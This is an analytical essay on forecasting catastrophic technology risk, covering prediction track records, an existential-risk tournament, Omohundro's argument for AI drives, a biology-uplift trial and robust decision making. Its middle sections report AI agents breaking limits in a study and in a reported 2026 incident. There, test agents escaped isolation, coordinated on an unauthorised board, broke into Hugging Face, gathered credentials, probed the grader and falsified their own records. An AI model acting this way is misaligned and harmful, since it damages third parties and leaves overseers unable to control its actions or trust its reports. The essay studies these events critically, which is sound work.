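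To test this, he asked the research firm Arb to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He chose them because they thought a lot about technology but are famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and ignored the fiction. Of the predictions for 30 or more years ahead that Arb could mark as right or wrong, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%.

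Some of the correct forecasts are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would study documents on telephone screens. But he also wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky concluded that the three writers together were perhaps "mediocre" but not "hopeless".

Dan Luu, who has worked at Google, set out to score the predictions of well-known futurists, starting from Wikipedia's list. Most had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Of the three he could score, Patrick Dixon got 10% of his predictions right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

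Karnofsky leaves out every prediction that Arb marked as "ambiguous" or a "near miss", while Luu leaves out only the ambiguous ones and counts near misses as misses. Arb put both in one category, so the exact scores under Luu's rule can't be calculated from the totals. But even if the whole category counted as misses, Asimov would still get 35%, Clarke 40% and Heinlein 28%, so most of the gap between the two verdicts must have other causes.

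Luu would have refused to score many of the statements that Arb marked as right. One was only a question about whether computers would make sport so predictable that people lost interest. Another was a prediction that pollution would become more obvious, which was already happening. Arb also made some doubtful decisions in the other direction. A reader of Karnofsky's essay noticed that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, although the first person reached space in 1961.

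The choice of people probably matters too, because someone known as a futurist may have become famous by making bold claims, whereas Asimov could sell novels without them. The samples are also tiny, with three science fiction writers and three scorable futurists.

Kurzweil's accuracy scores depend heavily on the grader. An ally put his accuracy at 86%, while Luu scored the list of predictions cited for that claim at 7%. Karnofsky relied partly on volunteers who had graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019. About 12% of their grades were "true", but when Luu averaged the grades for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 averages were closest to "true".

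Strict scoring like Luu's treats a technology that arrives late like one that never arrives, which is a drawback for anyone worried about a future danger. Kurzweil expected a typewriter that took dictation by 1985. Luu marks this as wrong and says that usable software, which still needed a lot of correcting, came around 2013. An investor who believed Kurzweil would have lost money, but someone who prepared for a dangerous machine on a similar forecast would have been right that it was coming, even though the date was wrong.

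Luu also looked at people who had predicted well, such as the programmer Steve Yegge and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. He thinks they succeeded because they knew their subject deeply, while the futurists had only a superficial understanding of theirs. This is plausible, but he chose these people from memory because their predictions had been good, and he admits that this may bias the comparison. Yegge was also mostly predicting only five to ten years ahead.

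Karnofsky expects today's AI forecasters to do better than the three novelists, who were mostly guessing off the cuff. Open Philanthropy's staff had spent thousands of hours on reports about when AI would transform the world, and had practised calibration, which means giving probabilities that match how often things happen. Luu objects that the answer in one of these reports depends mainly on how much cheaper computing power will get. The report's estimated chance of transformative AI is 34% if computing power does not improve after 2025, and 88% if it is free and unlimited. He says somebody without deep knowledge of computer hardware guessed the figure in between. If so, thousands of hours of work on the rest of the report would not make its conclusion much more reliable than that guess.

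### A tournament about the end of the world

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, avoided several of the problems on Muehlhauser's list because participants gave probabilities and two groups answered the same questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had done very well in earlier tournaments on short-range questions. The other 89 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and disease. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them with their own group and later with the other one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. It uses the results as its "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe.

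The organisers couldn't reward correct forecasts of extinction by 2100, because most participants will be dead by then and, if humanity is extinct, there will be nobody to pay. They gave bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The second bonus was meant to test whether people who predict others' forecasts well also predict distant events well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. Their accuracy might be a sign of good judgement, or it might only mean that they knew the other participants well.

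The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.1% for the superforecasters. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes all four figures from *The Economist*. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute gives medians of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

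The tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* was meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill and lead them to agree on good estimates. They didn't agree, and few people changed their minds, even though participants could be paid for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely ever to face an embarrassing score. They found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. If the two sides expect much the same events in the near future, those events will do little to settle their argument.

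The format may partly explain why the participants failed to agree, as some of them suggested in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. They had to argue in writing with mostly anonymous strangers, and one participant often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details.

The expert group was also unusual, so AI experts in general may not share its 3% estimate. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who took part were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about extinction.

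The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the wording had affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already considered the subject and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is reasonable, but a far smaller effect could still exceed the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

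### What the first answers showed

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this result and three standard tests of AI systems, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. In 2026 the institute again concluded from benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

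The experts' better forecasts about AI are weak evidence that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about green technology, where both groups expected too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts.

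Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting no change would also do well on any catastrophe until the year it happened, so the rule is useless for warning of one.

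The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy was related to their views of the long-run risks, and found that every correlation was close to zero. Thirty-eight questions would be a weak test in any case, since even a much longer record can hardly show who judges rare disasters well. So the results don't favour either 3% or 0.38%.

Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to price disaster stories, and the tournament is also the best available evidence about how well they would do it. It gives no reason to expect people who are skilled at judging ordinary risks to be better at judging unprecedented ones. But it suggests using many underwriters, because the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

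### Whether, when and how bad

Forecasts of whether a technology will arrive have a better record than sceptics suggest. About 45% of the innovations Kahn and Wiener predicted had arrived by the time Albright's experts graded them. About half of the three novelists' unambiguous predictions about what technology could do came true. Luu's figures are much lower, so the success rate depends on whose predictions are counted. Even so, a careful reader could have learned something about the future from the better lists.

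The record on timing is worse. Kahn and Wiener gave all 100 innovations the same deadline. Most of the novelists' predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average interval from the same writer's dated predictions. Forecasters who named dates have made large mistakes in both directions. Kurzweil expected self-driving cars by 2010, while the superforecasters thought a gold medal for AI by 2025 was very unlikely. Someone who plans to start preparing ten years before a danger arrives can't count on knowing when to start.

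The harm a technology will do is harder to forecast than its arrival, because harm also depends on how people use the technology. Karnofsky gives results for all of the novelists' predictions and for those about technology alone. Subtracting the second set from the first leaves the predictions about how technology would affect the economy and culture. This table omits ambiguous predictions and near misses.

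| Writer | What technology could do | Effects on the economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |

The numbers for Asimov and Heinlein are small, but all three writers did worse on effects. Dixon made a similar mistake about telephones. He correctly expected telephone lines to become cheap but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. This fits Hansson's view that people are bad at foreseeing a technology's place in society.

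These are everyday effects, not catastrophes. The best-known failed forecast of a catastrophe concerns population growth, not a new technology. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Ehrlich can't say that his warning prevented the famines, as forecasters of disaster often can, because he had written that they would come "in spite of any crash programs". Luu thinks famous pessimists have been no more accurate than famous optimists, based on what he calls a quick informal look.

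Ehrlich was easy to refute because he sounded certain. Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 3% chance expects humanity to survive, so its survival would hardly count against her estimate. Readers can use past lists of forecasts to judge that they should halve Kahn and Wiener's confidence, but they have no list of extinctions to help them judge whether to halve the experts' 3% or double it.

For catastrophic harm, the forecasting record supports the evaluability premise if an evaluation has to rely on the forecaster's past success. The record is much less relevant to mirror bacteria or the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), where the evidence came from chemistry and cosmic rays, respectively.

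The next batch of tournament questions can be scored in 2030. For one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The result will add evidence about how well people predict whether and when a technology arrives, but not about how well they predict extinction. People can still check predictions about some of the steps that might lead to a disaster, including how AI systems would behave.

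## What early warnings about AI got right and wrong

Some warnings about AI behaviour came long before anyone had built the systems they describe, and can now be checked.

Predictions of when AI would arrive have a poor record. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date. Experts' dates varied about as much as non-experts', with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years when dates after 2100 were excluded. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and colleagues weren't surprised, because people who predict AI's arrival get almost no feedback.

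"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" focuses mainly on predictions of what an AI would be like or would do. It suggests first restating such a prediction as a claim that could prove false, even if its author never put it that way, then looking for hidden assumptions and comparing the claim with whatever evidence exists. Readers then have to rely on the author's judgement only for what these steps leave unsettled. The paper tries this method on five famous texts.

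### Five famous predictions

The oldest of these predictions was in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and his co-authors thought that ten people could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They had divided the problem sensibly into parts. Armstrong and colleagues say their estimate would have seemed the most reliable one available, yet it was wildly wrong.

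The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in computing when he compared AI research to alchemy in 1965. He correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that computers would have great trouble with ambiguous language. But he also concluded that digital computers might be near their limit. A sensible reader in 1965 would have trusted the experts over Dreyfus and been wrong on the main point.

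In his "Chinese room" thought experiment of 1980, John Searle imagined himself answering questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. He argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. He didn't mean this as a prediction, and it puts no limit on what computers can do. But Armstrong and colleagues drew from his reasoning the testable claim that programs built from symbols with labels like "block" and "red" would not lead to general AI. They think the field's later move away from such programs bears this out.

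Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 did fairly well. Nine volunteers graded 172 statements, and 42% of their grades were "true" or "weakly true". Kurzweil was much worse at judging himself. One review he commissioned gave him 102 out of 108.

It would have been hard to tell in advance from the authors' credentials which of these predictions were good. The fifth text, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, matters most here because it is a warning about dangerous behaviour.

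### Omohundro's chess computer

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. One example is a superintelligent computer programmed only to play good chess. Improving its own software and getting more computing power would help it play better, so it has a reason to do both. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would stop it from winning games. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Later writers call the general idea instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same few means.

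Armstrong and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of the thesis. The weak version is that an AI of a generic design *could* develop these drives. They consider this almost certainly true, because each step in the story makes the computer better at what its programmers built it to do. The strong version, that such an AI very probably *would* develop them, requires several more assumptions.

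Omohundro assumed that an AI would rewrite its goals as a utility function, a single scale on which it ranks all outcomes, because an agent without one can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader could keep offering him swaps until he ran out of money. But people have inconsistent preferences and seldom go bankrupt this way, because they notice after a few swaps. An AI that lost only a few pennies would have little reason to rewrite all its goals, and it might lose something it valued by doing so.

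Human behavior also counts against the strong claim that nearly all advanced AIs would seek power. Many people turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational, and anyone who makes the claim has to explain why AIs would be different. One possible explanation is that an AI's goals would be much simpler than a person's, so it would sacrifice everything else to them. Armstrong and colleagues found this plausible but unproven.

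They also found the warning more credible because its defenders had found a flaw in every easy solution that critics kept proposing. This is weak evidence, since a danger can be unlikely even if nobody knows how to rule it out. Their best suggestion was to treat Omohundro's AI as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, and to ask how a real system would differ from it.

### A controlled test

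It took more than fifteen years for systems to appear on which anyone could test this. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, cites experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI systems resisted deactivation, misreported their activities and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. However, the experimenters had put the systems in adversarial settings, and in some cases a system may simply have misread its instructions because nobody had told it whether finishing its task mattered more than allowing a shutdown.

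Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed a study to avoid this problem. They gave ten AI models seven realistic computing jobs to do as agents, using software tools and working by themselves. In one job, the agent had to save the results of a long computation before a cost control stopped it. It could export the results or request an extension, but it could also disable the control. In another, it could cover a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without approval.

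Each job came in eight versions. In the basic version, the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route worked. The other versions changed things like whether anyone was watching, how clear the rule was, how much was at stake and whether the official route was blocked. Each model did every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total. The researchers scored the runs mainly by checking the state of the computer afterwards, so they did not have to trust an agent's account of its reasons.

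Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these, taking it in roughly 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. The total covers all eight versions, including two in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so 5.1% is not exactly the rate at which agents broke the rules.

Blocking the official route had the biggest effect, raising the rate at which agents used the forbidden shortcut by 15.7 percentage points over the basic version, or 33 more runs out of 210. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. The increase fits Omohundro's reasoning, because agents used the shortcut more often when they could not complete the task without it. But the totals imply that agents left the shortcut alone in more than 70% of the blocked runs, whereas an AI that would sacrifice anything to its goal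 would have taken it every time it could.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that some of the seven shortcuts are not classic cases of seeking resources or avoiding shutdown, and that taking one does not require a plan against anyone's interests.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Two months after this study appeared, agents at OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale. The company was testing how well several of its models could hack by having each agent break into a piece of software and return a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended to keep the agents offline and separate from one another, but they got around both restrictions. From 11 to 13 July 2026, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They gained extensive control over some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

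OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the incident. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research conducted an outside inquiry, published as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

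In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets. A month later, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the data they had to return. But they expected the program to check whether they had obtained it honestly, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, and the attack did not improve their scores.

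Parts of this incident closely resemble Omohundro's chess computer. OpenAI says that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group later. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of what they had done, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. Hiding their actions makes it harder for people to interfere, but it is not the same as resisting shutdown. OpenAI does not include resisting shutdown among the four patterns of misbehaviour it identifies behind the incident, which are cheating for reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and adopting other agents' goals.

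In other ways the agents were nothing like Omohundro's chess computer, a single machine that protects a fixed goal. Müller doubted that an AI must have goals. These agents did have goals, but they dropped them easily. Some ran experiments that might make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead because another agent had posted the word "GO". Others read the message board, called the attack unethical and left, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

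The older texts discuss none of this because they did not anticipate language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can be persuaded by other agents.

### Did the test cause the behaviour?

One can read the incident as a prediction coming true, or as the result of a badly designed test on a badly protected network. There is plenty of evidence for the second reading. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and software from ChatGPT.

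OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company had improved that system with the benefit of hindsight, and it may prefer to stress causes it can fix.

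Weak security helps explain why the agents succeeded, but it explains less about why they tried. The impossible tasks help explain the attempt, which fits the controlled study, where blocking the official route had the largest effect. But people are often given impossible tasks at work, and they normally report them. Training may also have contributed. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the attack had cheated increasingly often during one training run, and that the training had rewarded this. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as of security.

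The two readings are therefore compatible. Omohundro said the drives would appear *unless* somebody counteracted them, and OpenAI was running a model with much of the counteraction removed. But that condition makes his claim hard to refute. If an AI grabs resources, the claim looks right, and if it doesn't, a defender can say that its makers must have counteracted the drive. A proper test would require specifying beforehand how much counteraction is enough, which Omohundro didn't do in his warning.

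The evidence about the incident also has gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July, so they did not study the earlier behaviour during training. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators studied only those that took part in the message board, so the 700 attackers don't show how often agents in general would attack.

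### A warning that a trial did not confirm

A different warning is that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Language models do well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial to see whether the test results carry over to a real laboratory.

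The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

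Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters surveyed for a companion study had expected 27% and 12%. They greatly overestimated how many people would succeed and expected a benefit from AI that did not show up in the main result. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

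The trial had only nine successes in all, though, so its estimate of the effect is imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. The forecasters had expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the interval.

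Other results suggest a modest benefit. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

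The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill at using them will improve. The trial left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as getting the materials and setting up a laboratory. The result is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models had already made this work easy for beginners. It doesn't show how much a newer model would help a beginner, or how much any of these models would help someone with training.

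### From a behaviour to a catastrophe

Suppose that the break-in and the controlled study do confirm Omohundro's weak claim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains why this is still a long way from a prediction of catastrophe. He separates three claims:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many agents will therefore pursue power.
3. They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

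Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Almost nobody who wants a higher salary wants to rule the world. The OpenAI agents support the second claim, at least for some models under some conditions. They went further than most employees would to pass a test, but nothing in METR's account of their motives suggests that they sought control over people.

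Thorstad also argues that language models are less dangerous than the AIs in older arguments because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This answers the fear that an AI would take a careless instruction literally, but it is much less reassuring about what an AI will do while working on a task. One of the agents in July wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then noted that it would still serve the goal. Understanding the rule did not stop the attack, although it may be why some other agents refused to join.

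It is possible to work out how much a confirmed behaviour should change someone's estimate of the risk. Let C be a catastrophe caused by AIs that seek power, and let S be the statement that AIs will seek power in the relevant way. C can happen only if S is true, so once somebody learns that S is true, the probability of C becomes:

P(C|S) = P(C) / P(S)

A pessimist who had put C at 10% and S at 90% should raise her estimate of C only to about 11% when she learns that S is true. A sceptic who had put C at 1 in a million and S at 10% should raise his tenfold, to 1 in 100,000. So the people who gave the warning learn least from its confirmation, because they already expected it. The sceptic learns much more, but he can still reasonably think the danger is tiny.

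Even this calculation overstates the support for the warning, because S has to be the behaviour that the catastrophe requires, and nobody has observed AIs seeking power over humanity. People have observed agents taking forbidden access to finish a task, which is weaker evidence for S and justifies a smaller change. The argument that Thorstad examines also has other steps, such as the behaviour growing until humans lose control altogether, and the break-in provides little evidence about whether that would happen. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs had ended, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only about a week later. The absence of a catastrophe also provides little evidence, since hardly anyone expected the models of 2026 to be able to cause one.

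Omohundro's success is a problem for the strictest version of the evaluability premise. He reasoned about machines that nobody had built and identified a kind of misbehaviour that turned up in real ones about eighteen years later. But researchers needed working systems to find that it appeared in 17% of the runs by two models and 2% of the runs by eight others, and that a different set of instructions and software could make it a hundred times rarer.

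## Whether sensible mitigation requires an evaluation of the risk

A government in 2008 could have learned from Omohundro's reasoning what kind of misbehaviour to prepare for, but not how likely it was to end in a catastrophe. If sensible mitigation requires an evaluation of the risk, the government had no sensible way to prepare. But how much people need to know about a risk depends on what they propose to do about it, as a short calculation shows.

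### How likely the harm has to be

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L and has probability p. For a price c, a government can buy a measure that removes a share e of that probability. The expected loss is pL without the measure and (1 − e)pL with it, so the measure saves epL on average. A government that cares only about expected costs and benefits should buy it if epL is greater than c, which is the same as:

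p > c/(eL)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold.

In this example, the loss is $10 trillion and the measure removes 10% of its probability, p. The two values of p are 0.38% and 3%, the median estimates of the probability of extinction by AI that superforecasters and AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The example is only an illustration, since human extinction would be a far greater loss than $10 trillion. The table shows what the measure would gain or lose on average at three prices.

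| Price | Decision threshold | Net gain if p is 0.38% | Net gain if p is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | $2.8 billion | $29 billion |
| $10 billion | 1% | −$6.2 billion | $20 billion |
| $100 billion | 10% | −$96.2 billion | −$70 billion |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of eight, but the difference affects whether they should buy the measure only if it costs $10 billion. Both groups should buy it at $1 billion and refuse it at $100 billion.

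The conditional premise is false if "evaluate" means "find the probability", because nobody has to choose between 0.38% and 3% before buying the $1 billion measure. But the buyers still had to judge that p was above 0.1%, so the premise holds if "evaluate" means "judge on grounds good enough to guide a choice". In that sense, the evaluation needed varies with the measure, and a defender of waiting has to argue the case separately for each one. For example, someone who thinks nobody can tell 0.38% from 3% has a good reason to hesitate over a $10 billion measure, but not over the $1 billion one.

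Even the easy decisions depend on a range of estimates whose limits somebody has to defend. The range in the example runs between two medians, and many participants' estimates fell outside it. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the top quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 12% or more, which would justify even the $100 billion measure. The bottom quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to show on a graph. Anyone who puts p at 0.05% should refuse the measure even at $1 billion, and its supporters have to argue about the size of the risk to persuade them otherwise.

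They also need a value for e. If the $1 billion measure removed only 1% of the probability, it would be worth its price only if p were at least 1%, and the two groups would disagree about it again. At p = 0.38%, it has to remove at least 2.6% of the probability. The value of e may be as speculative as p, because nobody can test a safeguard on a technology that doesn't exist, as engineers can test sprinklers by setting fire to a test building. Refusing to build the technology is an exception. A ban on mirror bacteria, for example, would remove nearly all of the risk from them if everybody obeyed it, however large that risk was.

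A larger loss lowers the threshold. If L were $1,000 trillion, every threshold in the table would be a hundred times lower, and both groups should buy the measure at all three prices. Some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because it would prevent all the human lives that might follow. The threshold is then close to zero for any measure that has any effect, and a tiny probability is enough to justify halting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this conclusion and compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely his existence is, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. With an unlimited loss, the decision threshold becomes a mere possibility argument. It would recommend both a ban on AI, because AI might kill everybody, and a crash programme to build it, because AI might save everybody from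 something else.

### Choosing without an agreed probability

If the measure costs $10 billion, a government could try taking a weighted average of the two estimates. The average is above the 1% threshold if the 3% estimate gets a weight of at least 24%, so an official who thinks there is a one in four chance that the AI experts are right should buy the measure. But people who disagree about p will probably disagree about the weights too.

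The official could instead compare the two possible mistakes. Decision theorists use "regret" for the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved in the same circumstances. Buying the measure has an expected regret of $6.2 billion if 0.38% is right, and refusing it has one of $20 billion if 3% is right. An official who wants to minimize the largest expected regret should therefore buy, without deciding which estimate is more likely. This rule avoids the dispute over weights, but it gives a lot of power to whoever makes the highest estimate. If the upper estimate were 1.2%, refusing would have an expected regret of at most $2 billion, and the official should refuse under the same rule.

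Lempert and colleagues made regret part of a more elaborate method called robust decision making, which they designed for deep uncertainty. Analysts usually begin with a forecast and then look for the plan that suits it best. In robust decision making, they begin with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as using computers to make better decisions, not better predictions. The method has four steps, which Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, set out:

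1. The people involved in a decision list their goals, the actions they could take, and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model of a proposed plan hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions.
3. They search the results for conditions that the plan's failures have in common.
4. They compare possible improvements with the cost of making them, then revise the plan and repeat the process until the decision-makers are satisfied.

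One user was the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water wholesale in southern California. Its 2005 plan, which did not account for climate change, was to meet growing demand with 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water. Two years later, RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and how well the agency would carry out the plan. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost by 2030, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

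The analysts found that the plan failed mainly when three conditions occurred together: rainfall dropped by 10% or more, the amount of rain soaking into the ground dropped by 3% or more, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any one was missing, the plan usually succeeded. The agency could therefore stop arguing about the climate in general and ask what it would do if all three occurred.

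The agency planned to check every five years whether the gap between expected supply and demand had grown too large, and to act if it had. This change alone reduced failures to about 30, even though the agency's first steps stayed the same. The agency also decided to expand recycling and store more water from wet years, which brought the number down to 25. Making every proposed improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures, but would have been harder to carry out. RAND, which developed the method, says that even customers who doubted climate change supported the new plan.

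Nobody had to agree on the probability of a dry future to make this decision. But failing in 25 cases is better than failing in 120 only if the 25 are not much more likely or much worse than the 120. If all 25 were also among the original 120, the new plan would be at least as good at avoiding failure whatever the probabilities. If some were new, the comparison would depend on how likely each case was, and counting cases treats them all as equally likely.

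Checking and adjusting also helped in Lempert and colleagues' 2003 study of sustainable development. They tested 16 fixed policies for making economic growth less polluting, and each did very badly in some futures. A modest policy called Slight Speed-Up did well in all three scenarios borrowed from an earlier study, but failed when one scenario's assumptions changed slightly. The most robust policy set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted the effort every year, easing off if it became too expensive. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes 2005) calls this mechanism a safety valve.

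The method is harder to use on a technology that nobody has built. Nobody has a model of how an AI design leads to human extinction that is comparable to RAND's model of how rain becomes drinking water. Analysts who disagree about the right model can run several, but they will miss any disaster that none of the models includes. Lempert and colleagues dealt with this partly by asking a panel to imagine surprises and testing their policies against those too.

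Probability also tends to matter again in the final decision. Even the best policy in the 2003 study did poorly in a few futures, and Lempert and colleagues call leaving those futures uncovered a "wager". Whether to take it depends on how likely those futures are.

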